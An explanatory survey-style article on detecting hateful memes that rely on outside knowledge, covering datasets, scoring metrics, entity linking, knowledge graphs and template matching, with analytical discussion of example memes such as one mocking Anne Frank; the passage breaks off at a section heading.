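# Using outside knowledge to detect hateful memes that depend on background

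## What a meme expects its viewer to know

An internet meme is an image, usually with a short text laid over it, that people copy, alter and share online. Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 for units of culture such as ideas and behaviours, as *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) recounts. Most memes are jokes, but some attack people for their religion, race, sex or a similar trait. Social media companies carry far more posts than their staff could read, so they use software to help find the hateful ones.

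Memes are hard for detection software because their makers usually expect viewers to recognise a face, a flag, a slang word or a stock picture without explanation. If the offence depends on that recognition, a detector can identify every word and object correctly and still miss it. *Background knowledge* means the facts, symbols, stereotypes or conventions that a meme relies on but does not show or state. A *background-dependent meme* is one whose hateful meaning nobody can recover from the image and text alone.

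*Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) discusses a meme that pairs a picture of Anne Frank with a caption about an oven and a smell of gas. Anne Frank was a Jewish girl who kept a diary while hiding from the Nazis in Amsterdam and died in a concentration camp. Viewers who recognise her and know about the Holocaust will see a joke about the gassing of Jews, while others will think the caption is about somebody's kitchen. The caption contains no slur or threat, and the picture is harmless by itself.

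### What counts as hateful

Much of the research in this field uses the data and the definition of hate speech from *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, by Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook (2020). *The Hateful Memes Challenge* defines hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics include race, ethnicity, religion, caste, nationality, immigration status, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, illness and disability. An attack is violent or dehumanising speech (such as comparing people to animals), a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. The definition also counts mocking a hate crime as an attack, so it covers the Anne Frank meme.

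The definition has exceptions. A meme may attack a famous person if the attack has nothing to do with a protected characteristic. It may also attack a group that perpetrates hate, such as a terrorist organisation, but equating that organisation with an ethnic group is still hateful. Kiela and colleagues note that these exceptions bring "possibly subtle world knowledge" into the task. A detector may therefore need outside knowledge both to understand the meme and to apply the rule, since someone who has never heard of an organisation cannot tell whether the exception covers an attack on it.

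Trained annotators also disagree about such cases. Those who rated the Facebook memes reached a Cohen's kappa of 68.4, which Kiela and colleagues call moderate. Cohen's kappa discounts agreement by chance and reaches 100 when everyone agrees.

### Combining image and text, and knowing what they refer to

A detector can fail on a meme even when understanding it takes no unusual knowledge. Kiela and colleagues give the invented example of the words "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk. The sentence is friendly and the photograph is neutral, and they are insulting only in combination.

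To test whether detectors combine the image and the text, the Facebook group built *benign confounders*, which are copies of hateful memes with the image or the text changed as little as possible to make the meme harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the sentence into a compliment, and keeping the skunk but changing the text to describe how skunks smell makes the meme a plain statement. A detector that looks only at the text must give the skunk and roses versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. In the dataset, "dishwasher", a word that some hateful memes apply to women, appears at least as often in the harmless copies with a swapped image as in the hateful memes, so the word alone doesn't predict the label.

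The Anne Frank meme would pass the same test. Its caption would be harmless over a photograph of a stranger at a stove, and her portrait would be harmless with a caption about keeping a diary. Like the skunk meme, it is hateful only when its text and image are combined, but recognising the hate also requires knowing the history. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* lists the interaction of text and image as one challenge and the cultural and historical knowledge needed to recognise hate as another. However, a wrong answer could mean either that a detector failed to combine the text and image or that it lacked the history.

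Whether a meme depends on background also depends partly on who is looking at it, so the border is not sharp. The skunk joke rests on the unstated fact that skunks stink, but that fact is available to almost every viewer and almost any model trained on text from the web. *MemeInterpret* (Park, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of background knowledge as "the minimum amount of knowledge that is missing from the meme". Even students at one university differed over what was missing. Four annotators wrote it down for memes from the Facebook collection, and five others then edited the results. The editors changed 38 percent of the background entries, mostly to add facts they thought a reader would need.

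### Kinds of background knowledge

*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) treats background knowledge as one of ten dimensions of a meme's meaning, covering everything from actors' names to political parties and disparaging stereotypes. Sorting this knowledge by what a viewer has to recognise helps when building a detector.

- People and events. Park and colleagues describe a photograph of a startled old man whose hat identifies him as a Vietnam veteran, with a caption about putting popcorn in the microwave at a senior centre. The viewer has to know that the war traumatised many soldiers who are now old, and that popping corn can remind them of gunfire.
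- Symbols. A rainbow-striped flag may point to the LGBTQ movement or to a Pride event, as Hee and colleagues note. To a viewer who does not know the flag, it is striped cloth.
- Slang and homophones. In Chinese, "vegetable dog" is an insult for an incompetent person, according to Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Detection of Chinese Harmful Memes*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KID*, give a phrase that translates literally as "sand sculpture" and works as a vulgar insult through its sound. People also use the phrase to mock themselves; in their example a pointing gesture in the picture turns it against somebody else.
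- Template conventions. A *meme template* is a reusable image or format with a conventional meaning, to which users add their own text or changes; the website Know Your Meme catalogues many of them. *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (2025) gives the case of a picture of coloured rubbish bins. A literal description stops at the bins. Players of online games read it as a complaint about teammates who own fancy character outfits and play badly.
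- Stereotypes. One meme that Li and colleagues discuss sets a cooking scene beside text that hints at a woman's failure. The point depends on an old assumption that cooking is a woman's duty, which neither the scene nor the text states.
- Recent news. Another of their examples shows an ordinary bottle of Corona beer with a text that plays on the name of the coronavirus. Nobody could have understood it in the summer of 2019, and a model whose training data ended then would do no better.

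These kinds of knowledge overlap (understanding the Anne Frank meme requires knowing about a person and an event), but distinguishing them matters in practice because they are found in different sources. An encyclopedia has an article on the Vietnam War but may have nothing on this month's slang, and a stereotype rarely has a name to search for.

It is harder to establish how common each kind is among hateful memes. Kiela and colleagues classified the attacks in one part of their dataset and found that 14.0 percent mocked a hate crime and 15.6 percent used a negative stereotype. Both forms of attack depend on things outside the meme, so a sizeable minority of cases probably require some background knowledge. But these categories don't measure how much background a viewer needs. Some of these memes will be clear to anyone, and a meme in another category, such as the 17.2 percent that compare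 people with criminals, may depend on an obscure reference.

### How the HatReD annotators filled the gaps

Professional annotators also encounter references they do not know. Hee and colleagues allowed for this when they built HatReD, a dataset of written explanations for hateful memes from the Facebook collection. They recruited four native English speakers to write a sentence on why each meme is hateful. Each annotator saw the meme, the social characteristic under attack, the type of attack, and a list of *web entities*, which are names that a Google service associates with a picture. The researchers encouraged annotators to look up unfamiliar names in sources such as Wikipedia, and unfamiliar slurs in Hatebase, a database of hateful terms. An annotator who had never heard of Anne Frank could look her up, read about the Holocaust, and then reread the caption.

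The list for that meme shows how much judgement the procedure still required. It contains Madame Tussauds, Berlin, London, Anne Frank, Zentrum, wax sculpture and museum, so the picture may well show a waxwork of Anne Frank. That would fit how the collection was made, since its makers replaced the pictures in the original memes with licensed stock photographs. A person can see that only one of the seven entries gives the caption a second meaning. A program that fetched the article on Berlin would return accurate text that doesn't help explain the caption.

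Hee and colleagues ran four trial rounds, with 20 memes per annotator in each. The annotators rated one another's sentences and discussed the poor ones. The finished dataset has 3,304 reasons for 3,228 memes, a few of which attack more than one group. In a check on 1,200 of the memes, the annotators rated their colleagues' reasons 4.81 out of 5 for relevance on average, and all three raters chose the same score in 81.2 percent of cases.

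These are good scores for explaining why a meme is hateful. They are weaker evidence about detecting hateful memes, because the annotators knew from the start that every meme was hateful, which characteristic it attacked and how, while a detector has none of that information.

### From the meme to a decision

Detectors that use background knowledge automate roughly what these annotators did. The details vary a good deal, but the usual sequence has five steps.

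1. Read the text. Optical character recognition turns the letters in the picture into text that a computer can process. The Facebook dataset supplies this text ready-made, so research on it can skip the step.
2. Identify the references. For the running example, this means getting from a picture of a girl to the name Anne Frank. *Entity linking* is the matching of a name or a pictured thing to its entry in a reference source.
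3. Retrieve the missing knowledge. *Retrieval* means finding stored items that are relevant to the meme at hand and giving them to the detector. The store may be an encyclopedia, a set of templates, a collection of memes that people have already labelled, or a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts in the form of labelled links between entities or concepts.
4. Add what came back to the input, next to the image and the caption.
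5. Decide whether the meme is hateful.

*MemeGraphs* (2023) follows this outline with Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Its software detects the entities in a meme and links them to background text. Two people then corrected the automatic description of each picture and added background by hand, so the system is better evidence of what such knowledge can look like than of what software can find alone. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) describes a newer version in which one model writes one or two Wikipedia queries per meme and another turns the results into short answers about what the text and the picture convey. Like the HatReD annotators, both models are given the human label for the meme while they produce the background text.

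Many systems search using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent images or texts. A model produces these lists so that similar items lie close together. To find memes like a new one, the system computes the new meme's embedding and picks the stored memes whose embeddings are nearest to it. Other systems don't search. Lu and colleagues ask a language model to explain the caption in light of Chinese usage, then pass its answer to their detector. This is *model-written background*, an explanation of the references that a model produces from its own training, without a supporting source.

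A *vision-language model* usually performs the last step. It takes images and text as input and produces text or a classification. Developers can *fine-tune* the model by training it further on labelled examples of the task, or use it *zero-shot*, without that training or any examples in the input.

A mistake early in the sequence can look like a lack of background knowledge at the end. Hee and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write reasons like those of their annotators, and one of these models worked from a written description of the picture. For a meme with a portrait of an elderly white man and a caption about terrorism, the description left out that he was white, and the model named Muslims as the target. When the researchers added the word "white" to the description, the model named the right group. The missing information was visible in the picture and required no extra knowledge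 of history or culture.

### Datasets and their labels

Researchers test detectors on a handful of labelled collections, which differ in language and, more awkwardly, in what their labels mean.

| Dataset | Language | Memes | What the label marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | English | 10,000 | An attack on people because of a protected characteristic, or mockery of a hate crime |
| MAMI | English | 11,000 | Misogyny, with the types shaming, stereotype, objectification and violence |
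| HarMeme | English | 3,544 | Harm to an individual, an organisation, a community or society, in memes about COVID-19 |
| ToxiCN MM | Chinese | 12,000 | Possible harm to a person, a group or society, with or without a specific target |
| BanglaAbuseMeme | Bengali | 4,043 | Abuse |

The sizes come from Lu and colleagues' overview, except for the BanglaAbuseMeme figure, which is the sum of the portions that Li and colleagues used. A sixth collection, PrideMM, contains memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, each labeled as hateful or not.

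The same meme can have different labels in different datasets. The Corona beer meme counts as harmful in HarMeme because it targets an organisation, but it would not be hate speech under the Facebook definition because a beer brand has no protected characteristic. ToxiCN MM has a broader scope and includes what Lu and colleagues call dispirited culture, such as a meme whose maker compares himself to garbage. A detector could understand every reference in such a meme and still misclassify it by applying the wrong definition.

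The way researchers collect memes also affects how much background knowledge a dataset requires. Kiela and colleagues began with memes from public social media groups in the United States. For copyright reasons, they replaced each picture with a stock photograph that kept the meaning, and discarded memes for which they found no suitable replacement. Memes whose joke depends on one famous image are the hardest to rebuild, so Hateful Memes probably contains fewer familiar templates than social media does. Kiela and colleagues also removed memes with slurs, because a slur makes a meme recognizable as hateful from the text alone. This may have removed some coded vocabulary too.

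### How researchers score a detector

*Accuracy* is the share of memes that a detector labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. In the test portion of ToxiCN MM, 1,635 of 2,400 memes are harmless, so a program that labels every meme harmless has an accuracy of 68 percent even though it detects no harmful memes.

*Macro-F1* corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of the memes a detector puts in that class that belong there, and recall is the share of the memes belonging there that it finds. F1 combines the two:

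F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. The program that calls everything harmless has a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 1 on the harmless class, which gives an F1 of 0.81. Its F1 on the harmful class is 0. Its macro-F1 is therefore about 0.41, which is a much fairer measure of its performance than its accuracy of 0.68.

*AUROC* applies to detectors that give each meme a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1 (some papers multiply by 100). It does not depend on where a platform sets the cut-off for removal, so a detector can rank memes well and still have poor accuracy if its cut-off is badly set. Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main measure for their dataset and accuracy as a supplement, which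 is reasonable there because half of the test memes are hateful.

Kiela and colleagues had a new group of trained annotators label the test set. Their accuracy was 84.7 percent, with separate batches between 83 and 87 percent. The best model in the 2020 paper reached 69.5 percent, and one that read only the text reached 62.8 percent. By October 2024, the highest accuracy in a public ranking that Park and colleagues consulted was 78.8 percent. The human figure measures how often trained non-experts matched labels that an expert had double-checked, so it is not an upper limit on what a detector could achieve. Kiela and colleagues do not say how many mismatches occurred because someone missed a reference and how many because someone interpreted the rule differently.

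### Do the datasets mark which memes need background?

None of the datasets in the table labels whether a meme depends on outside knowledge. ToxiCN MM records whether the harm lies in the text, in the image or only in their combination. Benign confounders test the same distinction, which is separate from whether a viewer needs background knowledge. For example, the insult "vegetable dog" lies entirely in the text, but a reader still has to know the slang to understand it.

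The closest that a hate dataset comes to marking which memes need background knowledge is a label in *SAFE-MEME* (2024), which divides hateful memes into explicit and implicit ones. An implicit meme shows no open hostility on the surface, and annotators recognise it "through careful analysis and interpretation with relevant background knowledge". The label therefore combines careful reading with outside knowledge, which researchers studying missing knowledge would want to separate. MemeInterpret, by Park and colleagues, provides more detail, with written background for 6,810 hateful and harmless memes from the Facebook collection. However, it does not record whether a viewer could understand each meme without that background.

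Some ordinary memes have a yes-or-no label that roughly marks whether they depend on background knowledge. *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort 621 American memes by whether understanding them takes cultural or only general knowledge, and the model put 529 in the cultural group. One of the researchers labelled 200 of the memes by hand and agreed with the model on 95.5 percent. The proportion of cultural memes is a poor guide to memes at large, because the researchers had already dropped those that American raters found culturally insignificant. Only 27 of the memes are labelled "offensive". For hateful memes, researchers have mostly had to infer the need for background knowledge from a detector's mistakes. *ExPO-HM* (2025), for example, has a category for errors on memes that require outside knowledge, subtle links between their parts, or both.

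## Identifying people and symbols and looking them up in knowledge graphs

A detector cannot look up Anne Frank until it has her name, which the caption about the oven does not include. The software has to get a name from the picture, find the right entry in a reference source, and select the few facts relevant to the joke. A mistake at any step leaves the final classifier with useless or misleading information.

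### Reading the text and finding names in it

Researchers rarely measure how often text extraction fails, because most meme datasets come with the text already typed out. The typed text also has errors. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, found transcription mistakes, unclear spacing, watermarks and timestamps in the text supplied with MAMI, a dataset of misogynous memes. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google vision-language model, to extract the text from all the memes again. A watermark can mislead a system that looks up names more than a misspelling can, because it may contain the name of a website unrelated to the joke.

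The Radboud Entity Linker finds names in a text and matches them to Wikipedia articles. Brook and Markov ran it on the text of the 10,995 memes in MAMI. It found 6,598 entities, but in only 3,394 of the memes (31 percent). It found at least one entity in 45 percent of 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups.

Part of the shortfall arises because the linker struggles with names that are not capitalized, which are common in memes and tweets. In a tweet about visas for foreign workers, it matched a lower-case "trump" to the article on trump cards, so the background text was about card games. Brook and Markov also checked 100 random tweets by hand. The linker had tagged 79 entities, 18 of them wrongly, and had missed another 28. If every wrong tag was on a real name, it handled 61 of 107 names correctly, or 57 percent.

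The other cause is that many memes contain no name to find, because they show the person instead or joke about a whole group. One meme in MAMI shows a woman leaning over a car engine, with a caption that relies on the stereotype that women belong in the kitchen. Even a perfect linker would find no named person or event in that caption, though a viewer still needs to know the stereotype. The 31 percent therefore measures how often this method has any information to add, and better software could raise it only to a limited extent.

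Names can also come from a description of the picture. When Brook and Markov ran the linker on descriptions written by Gemini, it found another 4,478 entities. The most frequent were SpongeBob SquarePants, the film villain Thanos and the chef Gordon Ramsay, all familiar from popular meme formats. An encyclopedia article on Ramsay will describe his restaurants, which rarely helps explain the caption on a meme of him. Brook and Markov think that most of these entities are irrelevant to detecting hate. In their comparison of systems, adding the Wikipedia text lowered macro-F1 on MAMI from 0.79 to 0.78.

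### Faces and objects

A face detector returns a box around the face, and a face classifier adds a category such as sex or presumed race, but neither produces a name to look up. For the Anne Frank meme, they would detect little more than one girl.

Symbols are similarly hard to identify. An object detector can recognise everyday things in its training data, such as a hat or a dog, but hateful memes often depend on less common ones. Ron Zhu (2020) lists injuries, traditional costume and historical scenes among the things that standard software fails to recognise, in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain*.

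A system that does try to name people can get them wrong. Brook and Markov describe a meme with a picture of Bill Cosby, the American comedian whom many women have accused of drugging and assaulting them. Gemini misidentified the people in the picture as Carl and Harriette Winslow, a couple in the sitcom *Family Matters*, and explained the text as a warning against drinking too much. The classifier had labelled the meme correctly without background, but labelled it harmless when Gemini's explanation was added.

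### Reverse image search and the first systems to use it

Reverse image search can produce a name without recognising the face. The service searches the web for copies or close matches of the picture and returns the names that appear with them. The HatReD annotators received these names, called *web entities*. The method works much better for a famous photograph reproduced on thousands of pages than for a private snapshot or a newly drawn cartoon.

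Zhu used web entities in the winning entry to the Hateful Memes Challenge, the 2020 competition built around the Facebook dataset. He preferred them to a fixed source such as Wikipedia because new memes appear every few days or weeks. The entry also used FairFace, a classifier that assigns a race and a gender to each face. Zhu's software attached these labels to the person whose outline overlapped the face most, then gave the model all the labels as extra words, each tied to a region of the picture. Tying words to regions matters because a caption's position can change its meaning. Zhu gives the example of a household appliance's name, which is an insult when placed over a woman but harmless elsewhere in the picture.

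The entry combined four kinds of model and reached an AUROC of 0.845, compared with about 0.71 for unmodified existing models. Outside labels account for only part of that difference. They improved VL-BERT and ERNIE-ViL, but UNITER and Oscar did no better or got worse. Zhu shows these effects as training curves and gives no numbers for them. Reusing a component that had learned to judge whether a picture and a sentence match, a change that involves no outside knowledge, raised UNITER's AUROC from 0.765 to 0.778.

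The FairFace labels describe a person's apparent race or sex, which is visible in the picture, so they are not background knowledge in the sense used here either. They help a model that reads pictures poorly, as the word "white" did in the terrorism meme that Hee and colleagues corrected. Zhu thought that the web entities, which are names without facts about them, "only solve half of the problem", and he suggested getting the facts from Wikidata or ConceptNet.

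*MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) measured the contribution of web entities separately. It used HarMeme, the collection about COVID-19, and a second collection of 3,552 memes about US politics. Both are labelled for harm, which is broader than hate. The system starts from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give images and texts comparable embeddings. It adds crops of the faces and objects in the meme, and the web entities that Google returns. For a harmless joke about working from home, the entities included the film *Interstellar* and its director, Christopher Nolan.

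| Version of the system | Accuracy on COVID-19 memes (%) | Accuracy on US politics memes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 74.23 | 80.55 |
| CLIP with cropped faces and objects | 77.65 | 84.16 |
| CLIP with web entities | 78.10 | 84.02 |
| All of these, with image and text simply joined | 80.75 | 86.20 |
| Full system, which learns how much weight to give image and text | 83.82 | 89.84 |

Web entities raised accuracy on the COVID-19 memes by 3.9 points, or about 14 of the 354 test memes. The cropped faces and objects, which add visual detail but no names, raised it by 3.4 points, so the extra detail helped about as much as identifying what the picture showed. A better way of combining image and text added another three points. The full system beat the best of ten other models by about 2.5 points on each collection.

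A name can also help a classifier that has no background information about the person. In the politics collection, 963 of the 1,706 harmful memes target an individual, so a model can learn to associate politicians' names with harm. MOMENTA scored lower on the political memes when Pramanick and colleagues trained it on COVID-19 memes instead of political ones, with a macro-F1 of 80.25 out of 100 rather than 88.26. CLIP alone, trained on political memes, also scored 80.25.

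Reverse image search can also return words that are accurate but useless. For a meme that annotators had labelled very harmful, the search gave MOMENTA "palace", "summer" and "mansion", and the system failed to detect the harm. The words probably described the building, but they were unrelated to why anyone had posted the meme.

Both systems are now outdated. The classifiers that Zhu and Pramanick and colleagues extended contained far less background knowledge than current vision-language models, which can identify many well-known pictures without a search, as Gemini did with SpongeBob and Thanos. The two systems' mixed results still matter for judging newer work, because added labels can improve a score for reasons unrelated to background knowledge.

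### What ConceptNet, Wikidata and Hatebase contain

A linker can match a correct name to the wrong entry in a knowledge graph. "Anne Frank" could mean the diarist, one of the films about her or the museum in her hiding place. General-purpose linkers do worst with symbols and slang, which seldom look like names. *They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds curated dictionaries of cultural references to a standard linker, though these help only with references that someone has already entered.

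The CROSS-ALIGN+ system draws on ConceptNet, Wikidata and Hatebase. ConceptNet is a graph of general knowledge that links words and phrases by everyday relations, such as what a thing is for or where people find it. Wikidata, which anyone can edit, holds statements about particular people, places, organisations and events. Hatebase, which the HatReD annotators used to look up unfamiliar slurs, is more like a dictionary than a graph.

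| Source | What it can supply | What it usually lacks | What it offers for the Anne Frank meme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | Common associations between everyday things | Particular people, recent events and niche references | An oven is for cooking |
| Wikidata | Dates, places and relations for named people and events | Stereotypes, jokes and the implied meaning of a caption | She died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp |
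| Hatebase | Slurs and other hateful terms | Hostility in ordinary words, and anything in a picture | Nothing, because the caption contains no slur |

Hatebase has little to match in the Facebook collection because Kiela and colleagues removed memes with slurs. It should be more useful on memes taken directly from social media, as long as their makers haven't switched to newer words.

Lookup works best when a single symbol carries the hateful association. Tripathi and colleagues give the example of a meme that pairs Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character adopted by the American far right, with a caption welcoming somebody to the neighbourhood. One stored fact, that the frog is associated with far-right groups, is enough to change how the caption reads. But people also use the frog in jokes that have nothing to do with politics, and the lookup returns the same fact for those, so the detector still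 has to decide whether the association applies.

General knowledge graphs are also poorly suited to representing the conventions of memes. In *SemioMeme*, Sherratt, Elayan and Dethlefs built a graph that links meme concepts by their cultural connections. They point out that memes that look alike can have distinct cultural meanings, while memes with related meanings may look nothing alike. Both points are hard to express as facts about the person in the picture.

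### The Anne Frank meme, from picture to fact

An entry for a famous person contains far more than a detector can use. Zhu notes that a Wikidata entity can have dozens of kinds of relation, so it is hard to extract a small but informative part. The whole procedure might run as follows for the Anne Frank meme.

1. Text extraction gives a caption about an oven and a smell of gas.
2. A program that looks for names in the caption finds no mention of Anne Frank.
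3. A face detector marks one face and gives it no name.
4. Reverse image search returns seven web entities, among them Anne Frank, Berlin, Madame Tussauds and wax sculpture.
5. An entity linker matches "Anne Frank" to the diarist's entry in Wikidata. It may match the other six just as correctly, although they don't help.
6. The system selects a fact from her entry. A good choice would be the statement that links her to Bergen-Belsen by the relation "place of death".

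The selected fact is true and relevant, but it doesn't mention gas or ovens. The system can follow links from Bergen-Belsen to the Holocaust, and from there to the gas chambers of the extermination camps. But Bergen-Belsen had no gas chambers, and Anne Frank died there of disease, probably typhus, so facts about her own death don't explain the gas in the caption. To understand the meme, a viewer has to infer that her portrait stands for all the Jews whom the Nazis murdered.

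The graph also lacks a link from the oven in this caption to a crematorium. It may record that crematoria contain ovens, and ConceptNet may record that ovens are for cooking, but neither fact determines what "oven" means under this picture. A system that ranks facts by their similarity to the caption could discard the fact about Bergen-Belsen and keep one about kitchens. If the classifier does receive the right fact and still labels the meme harmless, it has failed to combine facts it already had.

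### Three ways to give facts to a classifier

The simplest way to give a classifier a fact is to write it out as text next to the caption. *MemeGraphs* does this with background from Wikidata and a list of the objects in the picture and their relationships. Any language model can process this text, and a person can check it. But the added text can be much longer than a short caption, and a classifier may have trouble distinguishing it from the meme maker's words.

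A *graph neural network* keeps the facts as a graph. Shang, Youn and colleagues (2021), in *KnowMeme*, used one to detect offensive memes. In such a network every entity is a node with its own embedding, and the network updates each node with information from its neighbours. Garg, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Just KIDDIN’*, use a version that treats each kind of relation separately:

new h(v) = σ( Σ over relations r, Σ over neighbours u, of W(r) × h(u) )

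Here h(u) is the embedding of a node u that relation r connects to node v, W(r) is a matrix the network learns for that relation, and σ is a simple function applied to the total. After one update, a node for Anne Frank would contain some information from the node for Bergen-Belsen. After a second, it would also contain some from the node for the Holocaust, if that node is linked to Bergen-Belsen.

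The network of Garg and colleagues then averages all the nodes into a single embedding of the graph. Averaging is convenient, but a single important node among hundreds has little influence on the result. The system combines the average with the embedding of the meme through a *gate*:

combined = G × graph + (1 − G) × meme

The system computes the gate G, whose values lie between 0 and 1, from the graph and the meme together. Where G is 0.1, nine tenths of the combined value comes from the meme, so the detector can learn to ignore a graph that looks unhelpful.

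KERMIT, another detector, stores the facts in a memory and uses *attention* to filter them. Attention compares the meme with each stored fact, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the facts in those proportions. Ideally, Bergen-Belsen would get most of the weight and Madame Tussauds almost none. CROSS-ALIGN+ turns each fact into a short sentence, embeds the sentences, and uses attention to compare the meme's embedding with them. The model has to learn during training which facts deserve weight, but a label of just "hateful" or "harmless" gives it little guidance.

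### How much ConceptNet added in *Just KIDDIN’*

*Just KIDDIN’* presents KID-VLM, a separate detector from the newer, similarly named KID by Li and colleagues. KID-VLM takes concepts from the meme's text and from a description of the picture by LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model. It collects the ConceptNet entries within one or two links of those concepts, scores each for relevance to the meme, and keeps up to 750. Training also brings the detector's embeddings closer to those of LLaVA's descriptions, a technique known as *distillation*.

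Garg and colleagues report that KID-VLM outperformed RGCL, an earlier detector, on one of the two Hateful Memes test sets, with relative gains of 10.6 percent in F1 (from 67.20 to 74.29 on a scale of 100) and 0.5 percent in AUROC (from 84.46 to 84.86). Different versions of KID-VLM achieved these two scores. Most of the F1 gain depends on the choice of RGCL for comparison, because Pro-Cap, another earlier detector, already had an F1 of 73.46 on the same test set. On the other test set, RGCL has the higher AUROC, 86.72 compared with 86.11. On HarMeme, KID-VLM beat the best earlier scores by 1.2 points in F1 and 0.9 in AUROC.

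Garg and colleagues also tested the two sources of knowledge separately on Hateful Memes.

| Version | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added knowledge | 85.14 | 73.00 |
| ConceptNet only | 85.35 | 77.63 |
| Distillation from LLaVA only | 85.53 | 73.12 |
| Both | 86.11 | 78.63 |

ConceptNet raised F1 by 4.6 points but AUROC by only 0.2, so the graph hardly improved the ranking of the memes. The higher F1 may come mainly from a better-placed cut-off, which a developer could adjust without a knowledge graph. The baseline's reported precision of 78.00 and recall of 56.00 give an F1 of 65.2 by the usual formula, but the table lists 73.00. The rows may average over the two classes in different ways, and if so, their F1 scores are not comparable.

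When the model used both sources, AUROC rose with the number of ConceptNet entries, from 84.91 with 250 to 85.76 with 500 and 86.11 with 750, the most that Garg and colleagues tried. Distillation without the graph gave 85.53, so adding only 250 entries lowered AUROC. Following two links instead of one raised AUROC in some versions and lowered it in others. The method of combining the graph with the meme had a much larger effect than the number of entries or links. Multiplying the two embeddings gave 80.64, while the gate gave 86.11.

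Garg and colleagues acknowledge that ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts, may lack niche information. Many of the references in hateful memes are to people and events. A small effect in this experiment is therefore weak evidence against the usefulness of outside knowledge in general, but fairly good evidence that common-sense associations are not what these detectors were missing.

### The larger gains of CROSS-ALIGN+

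Tripathi and colleagues report much larger improvements from using ConceptNet, Wikidata and Hatebase together. They tested CROSS-ALIGN+ with eight vision-language models of about seven billion parameters each, on memes labelled for harm, hate, misogyny, offensiveness or sarcasm. On the hate task, which used 2,000 memes from the Facebook collection, Qwen2.5-VL's macro-F1 rose from 61.0 zero-shot to 74.3. Averaged over all models and tasks, the gain was 12.9 points compared with zero-shot, and 12.3 points compared with giving the same models similar labelled memes in their input.

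These comparisons change both the outside knowledge and the training. CROSS-ALIGN+ fine-tunes each model on labelled memes using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, while the baselines get no training. Fine-tuning teaches a model what a particular dataset counts as hateful, which would probably raise its score even if it learned nothing new about symbols or history.

A version that keeps the fine-tuning and drops the knowledge is a better test. Tripathi and colleagues report that dropping it lowers F1 by 7.0 points on average, but their figures do not fit together:

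- The scores for the full system in this test carry the label F1, yet they are identical to the accuracy scores in the main results.
- A second test, broken down by task, gives the full system with Qwen2.5-VL a macro-F1 of 64.3 on hateful memes, ten points below the main result.
- Without the knowledge, the same test gives 59.0, which is lower than the untrained model's 61.0. Fine-tuning would then have made the model worse.
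- Dropping the stage that writes explanations costs 2.3 points on average, although the system makes its prediction before that stage begins.

The direction of the effect is at least plausible. Without the knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL loses 5.3 points on hateful memes and 3.2 on sarcastic ones, which fits the idea that hateful memes depend more on symbols and references. The size of the effect remains uncertain. The test removes all three sources together, so it cannot separate the effect of a fact about a far-right symbol from that of a match in a list of slurs.

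Another experiment raises doubts about what the detector learned. Tripathi and colleagues replaced known hate symbols in the test memes with harmless icons that looked similar. Across this and three other kinds of alteration, macro-F1 fell by less than 4 percent on average, compared with 11 to 15 percent for the unmodified models. They present this as robustness. But if a symbol is what makes a meme hateful, replacing it should make the meme harmless, as in the benign confounders of the Facebook dataset, and a detector that recognized the symbol's meaning should change its classification. If the classification stays the same, the detector may have been relying on the caption or the general look of the picture.

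### When people correct the graph

*MemeGraphs* compares automatic graphs with graphs that people had corrected and extended. Adding graphs consistently improved on ImgBERT, a model that uses the image and text without them, but the automatic graphs were better suited to detecting hate than the corrected ones. If wrong or missing facts were holding the detector back, correcting them by hand should have improved the results.

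One explanation is that the classifier uses the added text mainly for clues about the subject. Words like "politician" or "flag" may indicate a topic on which many memes are hateful, and software may supply more such words than a person who keeps only what seems relevant. This would agree with MOMENTA, where cropped pictures helped as much as names. Alternatively, the corrections may have improved details that don't affect the verdict, such as the position of a hat, though that would explain only why there was no gain, not why the result got worse. Or the classifier may have been unable to use the corrected facts, even if they were the right ones. The Anne Frank meme would be an example, since even a flawless entry on her life would not explain the oven.

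Garg and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues both remove the knowledge altogether. This takes away the facts and the subject clues together, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. A more informative test would give each meme the facts for another meme on the same subject. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain could not come from the content of the facts.

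## Matching a meme to a known template

A knowledge graph can identify the person in a picture but may not show why people keep captioning it. Often they do so because the picture has become a meme template with a conventional meaning, which a detector can look up in another source once it recognises the template.

### Roles and attitudes

In *A Template Is All You Meme*, Bates, Christensen and colleagues (2023) use the example of *Is This a Pigeon?*, a cartoon still of a man gesturing at a butterfly. Meme makers usually put one label on the man and another on the butterfly. By convention, the man stands for somebody who misunderstands whatever the butterfly stands for, because he knows too little or sees everything through his own worldview, so labeling someone as the man mildly ridicules them.

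These roles can determine who is under attack. If the name of a religious group is written on the man, the meme presents the group as ignorant. If the name is on the butterfly instead, the meme may be a complaint that other people misunderstand the group. An entity linker would return the same encyclopedia article in both cases.

### Know Your Meme and the database built from it

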